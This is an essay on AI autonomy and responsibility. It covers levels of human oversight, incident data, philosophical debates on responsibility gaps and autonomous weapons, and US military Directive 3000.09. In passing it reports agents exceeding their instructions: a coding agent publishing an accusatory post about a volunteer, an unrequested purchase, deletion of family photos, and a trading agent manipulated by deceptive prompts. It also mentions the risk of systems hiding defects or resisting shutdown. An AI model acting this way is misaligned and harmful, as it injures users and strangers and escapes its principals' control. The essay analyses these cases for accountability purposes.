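# When an AI System May Act Without Human Intervention, and Who Answers for What It Does

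## The argument and its terms

An AI system acts autonomously when its action takes effect without a person approving it first. It does not need free will or moral standing to do so. A program that sends a bank transfer without anyone's approval acts autonomously, as does a car that brakes by itself. Companies, armies and hospitals that use such systems must decide what requirements a system has to meet before it acts alone, and who is responsible for any harm it causes. According to one argument, these questions are linked because a person who lets a system act alone accepts responsibility for everything it does, and so should use only a system whose conduct they could justify afterwards.

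Suppose a bookkeeper at a small wholesale firm leaves an AI assistant running overnight, with access to the firm's bank account and an instruction to pay suppliers' invoices as they fall due. The assistant reads each invoice, compares it with the orders and sends the money. It is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. The bookkeeper, who set the task, is the user. The wholesale firm, which put the assistant into service, is the deployer ("operator" in some American texts). The software company that built it is the developer ("provider" or "manufacturer" in EU law). One morning the bookkeeper finds that the assistant has paid £18,000 on a forged invoice, to an account that belongs to no supplier.

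### How closely a person watches

If the bookkeeper had approved every transfer, there would have been a human in the loop. If she had watched the assistant pay on its own, ready to stop a transfer, the human would have been on the loop. She was asleep, so nobody reviewed the payment or could stop it in time, and the human was out of the loop. These levels come from a scale by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which also has a fourth level, human support, for acts that remain a person's own, with the system as a tool. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the scale to code AI incidents. Under its coding rules, the person whom the action harms never counts as the human in the loop, and an organisation is in the loop only where a person reviews each case. A rule that automatically blocks transfers above £5,000 therefore still leaves the human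 out of the loop.

How harm divides between the levels is not very clear. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings, but their paper gives no breakdown by level. Two other collections do give breakdowns, though each uses its own scale of autonomy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) codes 695 incidents from two public databases. It classes 453 (65.2%) as low autonomy, where the user takes part at each step, and 242 (34.8%) as high autonomy, where the agent leads and the user only delegates, approves or observes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports 81 cases of actual harm in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 7 involved assistants, 2 involved systems that need approval, 40 involved semi-autonomous systems and 32 involved fully autonomous ones.

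The two sets of figures probably differ because Wang and colleagues include many harmful conversations with chatbots, while Kumar and colleagues concentrate on systems with tools and delegated authority. Neither set gives a failure rate, because both draw on publicly reported incidents and nobody knows how many systems of each kind are in use. The figures therefore cannot show that removing the human raises the risk. Wang and colleagues' qualitative findings are more useful. They sorted the failures into twelve kinds and found every kind at both levels of autonomy, but the failures affected people differently at each level. The high-autonomy cases include harm to people who had never used the agent, and actions that nobody could undo.

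### Four premises

The argument about the person who lets a system act alone runs as follows.

1. The system cannot itself answer for what it does.
2. When an action harms someone, somebody must answer for it.
3. Whoever let the system act alone chose to give up the chance to stop each action.
4. That person therefore accepts responsibility for all of the system's actions, and must be able to justify them afterwards.

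The word "responsibility" in the last line matters to the argument because it covers at least four relations. The first is causation, and many things caused the loss of the £18,000, among them the forger, the assistant and the bookkeeper's decision to go to bed. The second is answerability, the duty to explain and justify to those affected what happened, whether or not one was at fault. The third is blameworthiness, which requires a fault. The bookkeeper might be blameworthy, for instance, for having ignored earlier warnings about forged invoices. The fourth is the duty to compensate, which a firm may have even if nobody blames it for the loss.

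A person can cause harm without being to blame for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a scientist who stumbles because of a fly in her eye, breaks a glass tube and releases a toxin that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, it would be appropriate to punish her. Liability is the legal term for exposure to blame, punishment or an order to pay. Strict liability, unlike liability for negligence, does not require a failure to take reasonable care.

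The best defence of the first premise is DeBardeleben's *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026). An employee who misuses the firm's account may lose a job or a professional reputation, and knows this before acting. After a bad payment, engineers can retrain the assistant, restrict its tools or shut it down, but the assistant had nothing at stake. The people and institutions around it bear the consequences. DeBardeleben holds that better training does not change this, because alignment, the effort to make a system behave as people intend, only makes a bad action less likely, while accountability concerns what happens after one.

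*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) gives some reason to question the premise. Drawing on research into public accountability, it divides the process into three phases: someone gives information about their conduct, the other side questions it, and a judgment follows, possibly with a sanction. It then asks what software agents would need to take part, both in giving accounts and in demanding them. A payment assistant could plausibly manage the first phase and some of the second, by producing a log and answering questions about how it matched an invoice to an order. The third phase is harder. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, so as to avoid sanctions, but this assumes that sanctions matter to the agent. DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its defects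 or resist being shut down. The premise still holds for present systems if it is narrowed to the claim that a system cannot bear the judgment, even though it can supply an account of its action.

The second premise is a claim about what ought to happen, and practice often falls short of it. Allmendinger and colleagues compared their 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures that companies must file with the US securities regulator. Companies reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%). Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that none of the companies involved had disclosed, before or after the incident. This evidence is indirect, because such filings are meant to inform investors, not to give victims an explanation. But it suggests that companies rarely give an account of an incident when nobody has the power to demand one.

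*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes the premise that a harm for which nobody is responsible must be a moral disaster. A programmer can still repair the system to prevent a repetition, and a community can still honour the victim, for example with a funeral. This argument has some force regarding punishment but less regarding answerability, since a supplier who was never paid wants an explanation as well as the money.

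### Lending the machine a right to act

The third premise and the step to the conclusion need more support, because choosing to forgo intervention does not obviously make someone responsible for everything that follows. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, try to provide that support with a theory of rights. In their theory, every citizen is free to pursue plans without interference but has a duty to respect the same freedom in others. People who violate this duty forfeit part of their own right, which is why the state may punish them. Those who cannot take on the duty, such as small children, do not receive the full freedom.

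A machine cannot bear the duty either, but it needs something like freedom of action, since it would be useless if anyone could stop it or get in its way. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke resolve this by saying that the user has a right to act and in effect lends it to the machine, which then acts on the user's behalf. The user keeps the duty towards others, which existed before the machine acted. By "user" they mean a person, a company or a state, so in the payments case the word could cover the bookkeeper, the firm or both.

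They are more cautious than the fourth premise about how much the loan makes the user responsible for. They compare the user to a passer-by who helps an old man load a couch into his car and later learns that the man was stealing the couch. The helper made the theft possible and has to answer for that, though not as a thief. In the same way, the user is responsible for having used a machine whose actions could turn out badly, not for everything the machine does as such.

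Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke set out to find who is blameworthy or punishable, but the person they identify showed no ill will, recklessness or ignorance. Such a person seems to owe an explanation and perhaps compensation, which they do mention, rather than submission to blame. The theory gives good support to the claim that users must answer for autonomous systems, but I would not say it shows that users are blameworthy.

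### Matthias's challenge

The best-known objection predates today's AI agents. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias observed that the manufacturer or operator of a machine is traditionally responsible for what it does. He argued that learning machines break this arrangement because neither party can in principle predict their behaviour any more. Responsibility requires control and knowledge, so nobody can fairly hold the manufacturer or operator responsible when both are missing. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with what he called a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm these machines cause. He concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge this gap.

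Matthias claims that with learning machines there may be no responsibility to apportion. A gap in this sense differs from a case where many people bear some responsibility, though apportioning it can be very hard. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had left the doors open, somebody had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes.

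*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalist philosophers, who think the gap cannot be closed, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle the problem, and places various constructive proposals between them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the objection to current AI agents, arguing that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control. But complete control is a demanding standard, since employers lack it over staff and drivers lack it on ice, yet both answer for some of what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports Matthias's argument in a form that avoids this difficulty: the less people can control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

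Two replies deal with control. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) places control at the moment of activation. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon could have chosen not to, and that choice satisfies the control condition even if the weapon later kills the wrong person. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that responsibility does not require control at the moment of harm. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist is responsible despite having lost control of the car, because the driver knew of the risk, weighed it and decided to drive.

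Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke do not accept that knowing about a risk is enough to make someone responsible for the resulting harm. Nobody thinks a traveller is responsible for getting mugged on holiday if they knew that muggers exist but took due care. But the traveller endangered nobody else, and the harm came through somebody else's crime. The epileptic driver exposed a cyclist to a risk the cyclist had not chosen. The bookkeeper's position is closer to the driver's, at least where other people's money is concerned.

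The remaining question is knowledge, where the objection is stronger. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that a gap may remain when the consequences are unforeseeable. It adds that a user need only foresee the kind of accident, not the particular one, and has a duty to find out what kinds there are. Incident records help identify these kinds. When Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the twelve kinds of failure already on the list. A user in late 2026 can hardly claim that agents exceeding their instructions was an unknown kind of failure.

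The categories are broad, however. One incident in the collection began when a volunteer rejected code because an AI agent had written it. The agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Wang and colleagues classify this as a "boundary violation", together with much milder cases. Whoever set that agent to contribute code could have foreseen that it might overstep, but was very unlikely to predict that it would attack a stranger's reputation. Public records of such incidents do narrow the gap, since later users have less excuse for failing to foresee them.

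### What the system must be like

The need for knowledge also explains why the argument ends with five requirements for the system. A user who will have to justify a night's payments needs good reason beforehand to expect them to be right, and evidence afterwards of what happened. If the system does not meet any one of the requirements, part of that justification fails.

Reliability means doing the task correctly and consistently under the intended conditions. Without it, the bookkeeper cannot defend the decision to delegate. Suppose the assistant gets 99 payments in 100 right, makes 40 payments a night, and errs independently each time. The chance of at least one wrong payment each night is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A bookkeeper who knew that figure and still left the assistant unsupervised overnight looks careless, unless the payments were small or easy to recall. Obtaining a trustworthy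 figure is a separate problem. When Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke judge users mildly, they likewise assume that the machine was relatively safe and that the user had good reason to choose it.

That 99% applies to ordinary nights. Robustness is the ability to keep behaving acceptably when conditions or inputs change, such as when an invoice arrives in a new format or a supplier writes to argue for early payment. Without it, the user cannot treat last month's performance as evidence about tonight's. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a vending business. Over three weeks, people talked it into giveaways and zero prices until the business went broke.

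Predictability is the degree to which a person can tell in advance what the system will do and when it will fail. It differs from reliability. An assistant that always misreads handwritten invoices is unreliable with them but predictable, so the bookkeeper can withhold those invoices from it. Without predictability, a user cannot set sensible limits. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He had asked only for a search, so he had no reason to forbid a purchase.

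Transparency is the availability of records and explanations from which others can reconstruct and judge an action. Without records, nobody can justify an action afterwards, however reasonable it was. The bookkeeper could not establish whether the assistant had misread a genuine invoice or accepted a forged one. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, a user asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with some 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. It also matters who keeps the record, and DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing an action should never be its only approver and auditor.

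The last requirement is protection against misuse, which means safeguards against harmful use and against outsiders taking over the system. If these safeguards fail, the user answers for someone else's acts. An attacker who reached the dashboard of a trading agent used deceptive prompts to make it move funds, and nobody noticed the waiting instructions until 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet. Even if the owner could have justified every trading instruction they gave, they could not have justified that transfer. A dishonest colleague with access to the payment assistant would put the bookkeeper in much the same position.

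### Designers, deployers and profits

The bookkeeper can provide few of these properties. Wang and colleagues found that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how a deployer configures the agent, not only on the underlying model. The firm could cap payments or hold them until morning. Resistance to deceptive prompts and the quality of the explanations depend largely on the developer.

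This leads to the main rival view, that responsibility belongs to whoever designed the system or profits from it. Its supporters argue that the threat of blame gives manufacturers a reason to build safer machines, and that this reason weakens if users take the blame instead. A company that collects fees from thousands of customers can also spread the cost of an accident, but a bookkeeper cannot. Some users also have no real choice about using the system. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke discuss an argument by Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard that self-driving cars may one day be so much safer than human drivers that the state should require them. Passengers under such a law would not have chosen to forgo anything, so the third premise would be false of them. It would also be false of the bookkeeper if the firm had ordered her to use the assistant.

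Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that a careless manufacturer is also responsible under their theory. The user answers only for what remains once the manufacturer has taken proper care and supplied the information needed to decide whether to use the machine. They add that cautious users will favour the makers of safer products. The reply is strongest where customers can compare products and victims can prove carelessness. Where they cannot, strict liability for the developer would preserve the incentive to make safer products without anyone having to settle who was at fault. It would still leave open who has to explain the decision to delegate.

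DeBardeleben expects the deploying organisation to answer for the system, since it decides how much authority the system gets and what evidence to retain. He doubts that liability alone is enough, because it affects the system's actions only if the organisation has turned it into controls beforehand. In the case of the missing £18,000, the bookkeeper can explain why she left the assistant running, and the firm can explain why it gave the assistant an account without a cap. Perhaps only the developer can find out why the model treated a forged invoice as real. A rule that makes the bookkeeper answer for all of this is fair only if the firm and the developer have to tell her what they know.

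## A commander who accepts responsibility in advance

Philosophers have mostly used autonomous weapons to examine the last step of the argument, in which someone accepts responsibility for everything a system does. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Armies already expect officers to answer for what others do under their command. Commanders might answer for machines in the same way, and their agreeing to it beforehand might make this fair.

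### Sparrow's dilemma

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft bombing a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. The system has detected the surrender and attacks for a reason, not because of a targeting error or confusion about orders. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI system does it.

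Sparrow thinks someone must be responsible for killing in war. He argues that killing enemies without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who made the decision and why. He also gives a practical reason, which is that prosecutions cannot restrain armies if there is nobody to prosecute. He objects to weapons whose nature typically prevents anyone from being responsible for the deaths they cause, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. He does not demand a culprit for every accident of war.

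The programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. If the manufacturer warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. Like Matthias, Sparrow adds that programmers may be unable to predict or control a system that learns from experience. He compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

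The armed forces would rather hold the commanding officer responsible, by analogy with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow accepts the analogy for weapons that are merely inaccurate, but not for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. With such a weapon, the officer's orders influence the attack but don't determine it, so she risks punishment for a decision she didn't make.

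The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that would make others feel they had done a serious wrong if the offender turned out to be innocent. Damaging a robot or switching it off does not meet this condition. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war instead of a soldier would still put a person in danger.

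Blaming the machine is irrational because it cannot suffer, and blaming a person who did not control it is unfair. Sparrow therefore concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He compares them to child soldiers, who make enough decisions of their own to escape their commanders' control but understand too little to deserve punishment. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the dilemma for a while, but he expects armies to drop that requirement as combat becomes too fast for human decisions and enemies learn to jam the radio links.

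Sparrow uses "autonomous" for weapons that act on something like beliefs and desires of their own, not for every weapon that acts without human approval, and he exempts the weapons of 2007 from his argument. The dilemma also depends on his claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously.

Schieman rejects that claim in *The Soldier's Share*, because soldiers make their own decisions and their commanders still share the blame. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who, with three members of his platoon, murdered an Iraqi family. The army had waived its rules on criminal records to enlist Green, and at a mental health screening he had said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His superiors should have known he was unfit to carry a weapon among civilians. Schieman thinks a commander has the same duty to know a machine's limits and to restrict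 where and when it operates. Sparrow worries that this is unfair to commanders, and Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness".

Green's superiors had plenty of warning, however. The example shows that negligent commanders share the blame for what their subordinates decide to do, but not that a commander who checked everything and had no warning deserves blame too. That is still enough to refute Sparrow's general claim.

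### The "blank check"

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, try to cover that commander as well. They agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible, and that it cannot be the programmer or the machine, but they think he overlooked the possibility that a commander might volunteer. A person of high rank, such as a president or a general, would agree beforehand to take the blame and punishment for whatever the army's autonomous robots do, whether or not they work as intended. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. The agreement makes clear who will be held responsible but leaves open how much blame and punishment that person will face.

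The agreement alone connects the commander to the robots' acts, and she need not have caused them. Champagne and Tonkens point out that people often create connections by agreement, such as the one between the word "chair" and chairs. They admit that scapegoating works similarly, since a community decides to attach blame to someone. They think scapegoating is unjust because the person is chosen arbitrarily, and that informed, unforced consent removes the injustice. If someone forces the commander to sign, the responsibility passes to that person.

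They support the proposal with two existing practices. A ship's captain accepts blame for her officers' acts as part of the job, even when no clear causal chain leads back to her. People who volunteer for experimental research give informed consent, and so take on some of the responsibility for what may happen. The commander would likewise give up some of her freedom in return for the prestige of her office, and she would also receive the praise if the robots did well.

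The comparison with the captain shows that a post can make someone responsible for other people's conduct. But captains train and supervise their officers and can correct them, so they have some of the control that Sparrow's commander lacks. The comparison with research is weaker, because volunteers accept a risk to their own bodies, while the people a robot might bomb have not agreed to any risk. The commander's consent may answer the complaint that punishing her is unfair, but it does not make the risk fair to those people.

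Champagne and Tonkens also expect the arrangement to prevent harm. A commander who doubts that the robots will work as intended will refuse to sign, and then the army should not deploy them. A commander who is willing to sign will first insist on thorough testing. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept such terms, since widespread refusal might be enough to halt development. A cynic could say that each time a signatory goes to prison, another will volunteer and the killing will resume. Champagne and Tonkens reply that people learn from disasters, so volunteers should become scarcer.

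This deterrent is only as strong as the threat of punishment. Schieman recalls the American firebombing of Japanese cities under General Curtis LeMay. Robert McNamara, who helped plan the campaign, said decades later that the two of them had behaved as war criminals, and that LeMay expected prosecution only if the United States lost. A commander confident of victory may therefore sign with little hesitation.

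Champagne and Tonkens say they do not endorse the use of such weapons, but they argue that if an army deploys autonomous robots, somebody must willingly and publicly accept responsibility for the results. A president would have to accept this condition on taking office but would remain free never to use the robots. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a similar bargain in 2022, which they called the "moral gambit". As *A Moral Bind?* (2023) summarises it, an army may use an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended.

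### Blame without fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener criticised the blank check in 2022 with two dilemmas. The first starts from the idea that blame requires fault, which he defines as a harmful or wrongful act without justification or excuse. A commander can cause terrible harm without being at fault, perhaps because the risk she took was justified or because she had a good excuse for not knowing something important. Blaming her would then be a mistake, and her signature does not change that, just as people do not become fitting objects of hatred by declaring that they deserve it. If she is at fault, blame is appropriate whether or not she signed. Kiener says the same of punishment, because a criminal conviction condemns the offender as well as penalising them.

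The second dilemma is whether a commander could accept strict liability instead. In criminal law, strict liability offences are usually minor and carry little stigma, and they normally put the burden of a dangerous activity on those who benefit most from it. The commander's case is different because killing soldiers who are surrendering is among the gravest crimes, a conviction would disgrace her, and she is not the main beneficiary of the weapons.

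Her consent would weaken these objections if it gave her real control over what she was liable for. But she consents only once, when she takes up the post and cannot foresee what harm the robots will do. The army could give her more discretion, for example by letting her decline responsibility for particular robots while she remains in command. Strict punishment would then be less unjust, but whether anyone accepted responsibility would be a matter of chance, and the gap Matthias described would reopen.

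*A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) replies to Kiener and extends the blank check to all robots. Whoever activates a robot must now sign the check first. This answers the end of the second dilemma well. If the person refuses to sign, the robot stays off and does no harm, so discretion leaves no gap. Some useful robots might go unused as a result, though Champagne and Tonkens think that less autonomous ones could provide most of the benefits. Kiener's other objections to strict punishment remain, since the signatory still cannot foresee the harm and still faces disgrace for it.

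Their reply to the first dilemma is less convincing. They say that when no one is directly at fault, an "indirect fault" that the person has consented to is enough. The robot would have done nothing without the signature, and the signatory knew that it might do harm, even if she could not know that it would. But a surgeon also knows that any operation might kill the patient, and is not at fault for operating with good reason and due care. If activating the robot was reckless, the signatory would be at fault even if she had signed nothing. If it was not reckless, "indirect fault" seems to mean only that she was one of the causes of the harm.

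### Taking answerability

Kiener agrees with Champagne and Tonkens that people can become responsible by choosing to, but he thinks answerability is the only kind of responsibility people can take on this way. Someone who is answerable has to explain what happened, and may also have to apologise, find out how the injured are doing and take precautions against it happening again.

Kiener defends this power by analogy with promising, drawing on the philosopher David Owens. When someone promises to help a friend move house, the friend gains control over one of the promiser's duties and may insist on it or waive it. Owens thinks promises bind because people have an interest in having this control, and promisers have an interest in being able to grant it. According to Kiener, victims of harm have a similar interest. They want somebody to owe them an explanation, not just offer one as a favour,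 and they want to decide whether to press for it. If nobody is already answerable, only a person who takes on answerability can satisfy this interest. The interest alone does not create the duty, just as wanting a neighbour to be obliged to paint one's house does not oblige the neighbour to do it.

Only people who took part in developing or using the AI system can take answerability for the harm. A stranger could explain little, and the victims might see the stranger's offer as an insult or as an attempt to shield the people who ought to come forward. The offer matters most when it comes from those who were closest to the harm and contributed most to it. They can make it before or after the harm, because victims need an answer at least as much afterwards. Kiener thinks taking answerability can even be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do so.

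Because there may not be enough volunteers, Kiener would allow an army or an employer to require people in certain posts to answer for the harms an AI system causes. He would not allow them to require people to accept punishment, but having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden than a conviction. It also treats the person as a participant in a moral conversation rather than an object of blame. He admits that this still does not guarantee that somebody will answer for every harm.

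Champagne and Tonkens object to taking responsibility after the event. They classify the possibilities by who initiates the responsibility and when:

| | The person offers | Others impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm | "Blank check" | "Framing" |
| After the harm | "Martyr" | "Scapegoat" |

A fifth option is to pretend that the robot can bear the punishment. They compare this to what the villagers of Falaise did in 1386, when they dressed a pig in a man's clothes and hanged it for harming infants. They consider the blank check the only just option. They think a community should turn martyrs away, as it would a film star who asked to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. Martyrs also come forward too late to deter anyone, and there may not be enough of them.

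The film star is a poor example to use against Kiener, who excludes people who had no part in the harm and does not propose to imprison those who take answerability. The points about deterrence and numbers are stronger, although making answerability a condition of holding a post partly addresses them. Champagne and Tonkens now also describe the blank check as a form of "answerability" and accept that this does not by itself imply blame. But they still want the signatory punished if the robot does serious harm, so their disagreement with Kiener is about more than terminology.

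### An abundance of responsible people

In 2022 Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that AI creates responsibility gaps, but he has since argued that it does not. *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), his first article on the new position, starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver accidentally runs over a child. Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that type of harm. The driver meets both conditions, so he is answerable without being at fault and without having declared anything. *AI and Responsibility* (2024) applies the idea to machines.

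The supporting argument comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had reason to prevent the accident and failed through bad luck. If he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him, he would show contempt for the child's family. The next best thing is to answer their questions, even if he can say little more than that he took care and could not stop in time. Evidence that he took care can spare him blame, whereas it makes no difference under strict liability.

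Many philosophers would not call this responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Kiener claims only to offer the best explanation of what the driver owes, not a conclusive proof. A sceptic could say common decency explains it equally well. Kiener replies that if people reliably gave such answers, it would be unclear why anyone needed a further kind of responsibility, although blame would still be appropriate when the answers revealed a fault.

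With AI systems, many people meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has designed a self-driving car's software, which sometimes mistakes a short gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds the car up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they cause one on a foggy day. Kiener holds both people answerable for the whole crash. In his view, sharing responsibility with others does not reduce anyone's share, though a larger contribution may create a stronger duty to answer. Testers, regulators and interface designers may be answerable too.

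The difficulty is then that too many people are responsible. Nobody can question them all, and singling out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener uses this to give a new account of what taking responsibility achieves. The person who steps forward was already answerable, but by stepping forward she permits the victims to turn to her first without treating her unjustly. Champagne and Tonkens claim a similar advantage for the blank check, which identifies one person among the many who built, financed and switched on a robot. Kiener develops his position at book length in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025), drawing on legal models that include the waiver of state immunity.

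### One bombing under both proposals

Suppose a colonel sends six drones to destroy armoured vehicles on a mountain road at night and lets them choose their own targets. She has read the test results, which show that the drones made no attacks in several hundred simulated surrenders. She has limited them to four hours and to ten kilometres of road that all civilians have left. She has publicly accepted responsibility for everything they do. Shortly before dawn, one drone bombs fourteen soldiers who have left their vehicles and are standing under a white sheet. Investigators find that heat from a burning lorry made the sheet look like a camouflage net to the drone's sensors, a situation no test had covered.

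Under the blank check the colonel may lose her rank or go to prison, because she agreed to it. The soldiers' families see someone punished, and the next colonel has a reason to demand more tests. But a judge explaining what she did wrong could say only that she used a well-tested weapon within narrow limits and agreed to take responsibility for it. Kiener's first dilemma seems right about this case.

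Now suppose one test report had warned that the drones overlooked surrenders near fires, and she had failed to read it. She would be at fault whether or not she had signed. The signature still helps, because it shows prosecutors who made the decision and makes it harder for her to claim she thought someone else was checking the reports. It might also have led her to read them. An army could get these benefits by recording who authorises each operation, without committing to punish a colonel who did nothing wrong.

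Kiener's proposal works better for the careful colonel. She owes the families an account of why she used the drones, what she knew about them and what limits she set. She should also apologise and do what she can to keep the other drones grounded until engineers fix the fault. Even if she had not accepted responsibility in advance, she could do so the next morning. So could the engineer who trained the drone to recognise targets, but not a general who had no part in the weapon or the operation. On Kiener's later view, the colonel and the engineer are answerable even if neither volunteers. A rule making the commander answerable would settle whom the families may approach first.

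Her answer may still disappoint the families, who also want to know why the drone attacked men who were surrendering. Kiener distinguishes answering for one's conduct from explaining how a machine works, and the colonel can do the first without understanding the sensors. To learn why the drone attacked, the families need its records and the engineers' help, and the colonel's promise cannot guarantee either.

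An explanation doesn't compensate anyone either. Champagne and Tonkens consider a system in which victims receive restitution, usually money, and nobody has to be punished, but they doubt that it would do justice. For the careful colonel, restitution looks fairer than prison, particularly if the state pays.

The claim that a user "accepts responsibility for all actions" holds mainly for the duty to answer. The families may ask the colonel about anything the drones did to them that night, whether or not she was careless. Blame depends on what she knew and did, and accepting responsibility in advance cannot extend it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reached a similar limit by different reasoning, holding users responsible for having used a machine but not for each of its acts.

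The word "accepts" is harder to defend. Champagne and Tonkens require a public declaration, and they deny that living under a society's rules is enough to make someone responsible for a particular robot. The bookkeeper who left the payment assistant running overnight declared nothing, so the blank check gives no reason to say she accepted responsibility for the forged invoice. Kiener's later view does make her answerable if guarding against wrong payments was part of her job. It applies less clearly to kinds of harm nobody had thought to guard against, such as the coding agent's attack on a volunteer's reputation. If the person who set that agent to work had agreed beforehand to answer for whatever it did, someone would at least have owed the volunteer an explanation.

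## Military rules for autonomous weapons

The colonel limited her drones to four hours and ten kilometres of road. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, already requires limits of this kind. It governs how the US armed forces develop and use weapons that can act alone. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

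On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, a law-firm summary of the order. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version seems to have become public since, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

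### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if it finds its own way to them. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but choosing a model of tank is not specific enough to count. The colonel's drones were autonomous because she sent them after any armoured vehicles on the road.

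Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the armed forces use them. A commander can exercise that judgment beforehand, by choosing the place, the hours and the kind of target, so a person need not approve each attack. But the directive never defines "appropriate", so a commander cannot look up how much judgment is enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording when it revised the directive. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that changing the phrase would have been very significant, because American diplomats had made it a centrepiece of their position at the United Nations. Some vagueness is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down incoming missiles leaves less time for supervision than a drone searching for vehicles.

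Before a weapon enters service, engineers must verify its hardware and software, and testers must try it in realistic conditions against adversaries who take countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. If the software or the environment later changes, the weapon may need further tests. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It sets no numerical threshold for either, so a commander who wants an error rate has to find it in the test results.

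The weapon must also complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Such limits are useful even when nobody can predict the weapon's individual choices, because a commander can find out who is likely to be on ten kilometres of road tonight, but not who will be in a whole province next month. They do not protect people who are inside the area during that period, as the soldiers under the white sheet were.

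Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In the first review, they check the design, the plans for testing and the risk to people and things that are not targets. In the second, they check that the weapon has performed in tests as planned, that operators have adequate training and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings restarts the approval process.

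Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since included a section on notification of these waivers in the defence act for 2026 (summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). Reviewers may soon have more work, as the Pentagon wants a single headquarters for its drone efforts to start operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

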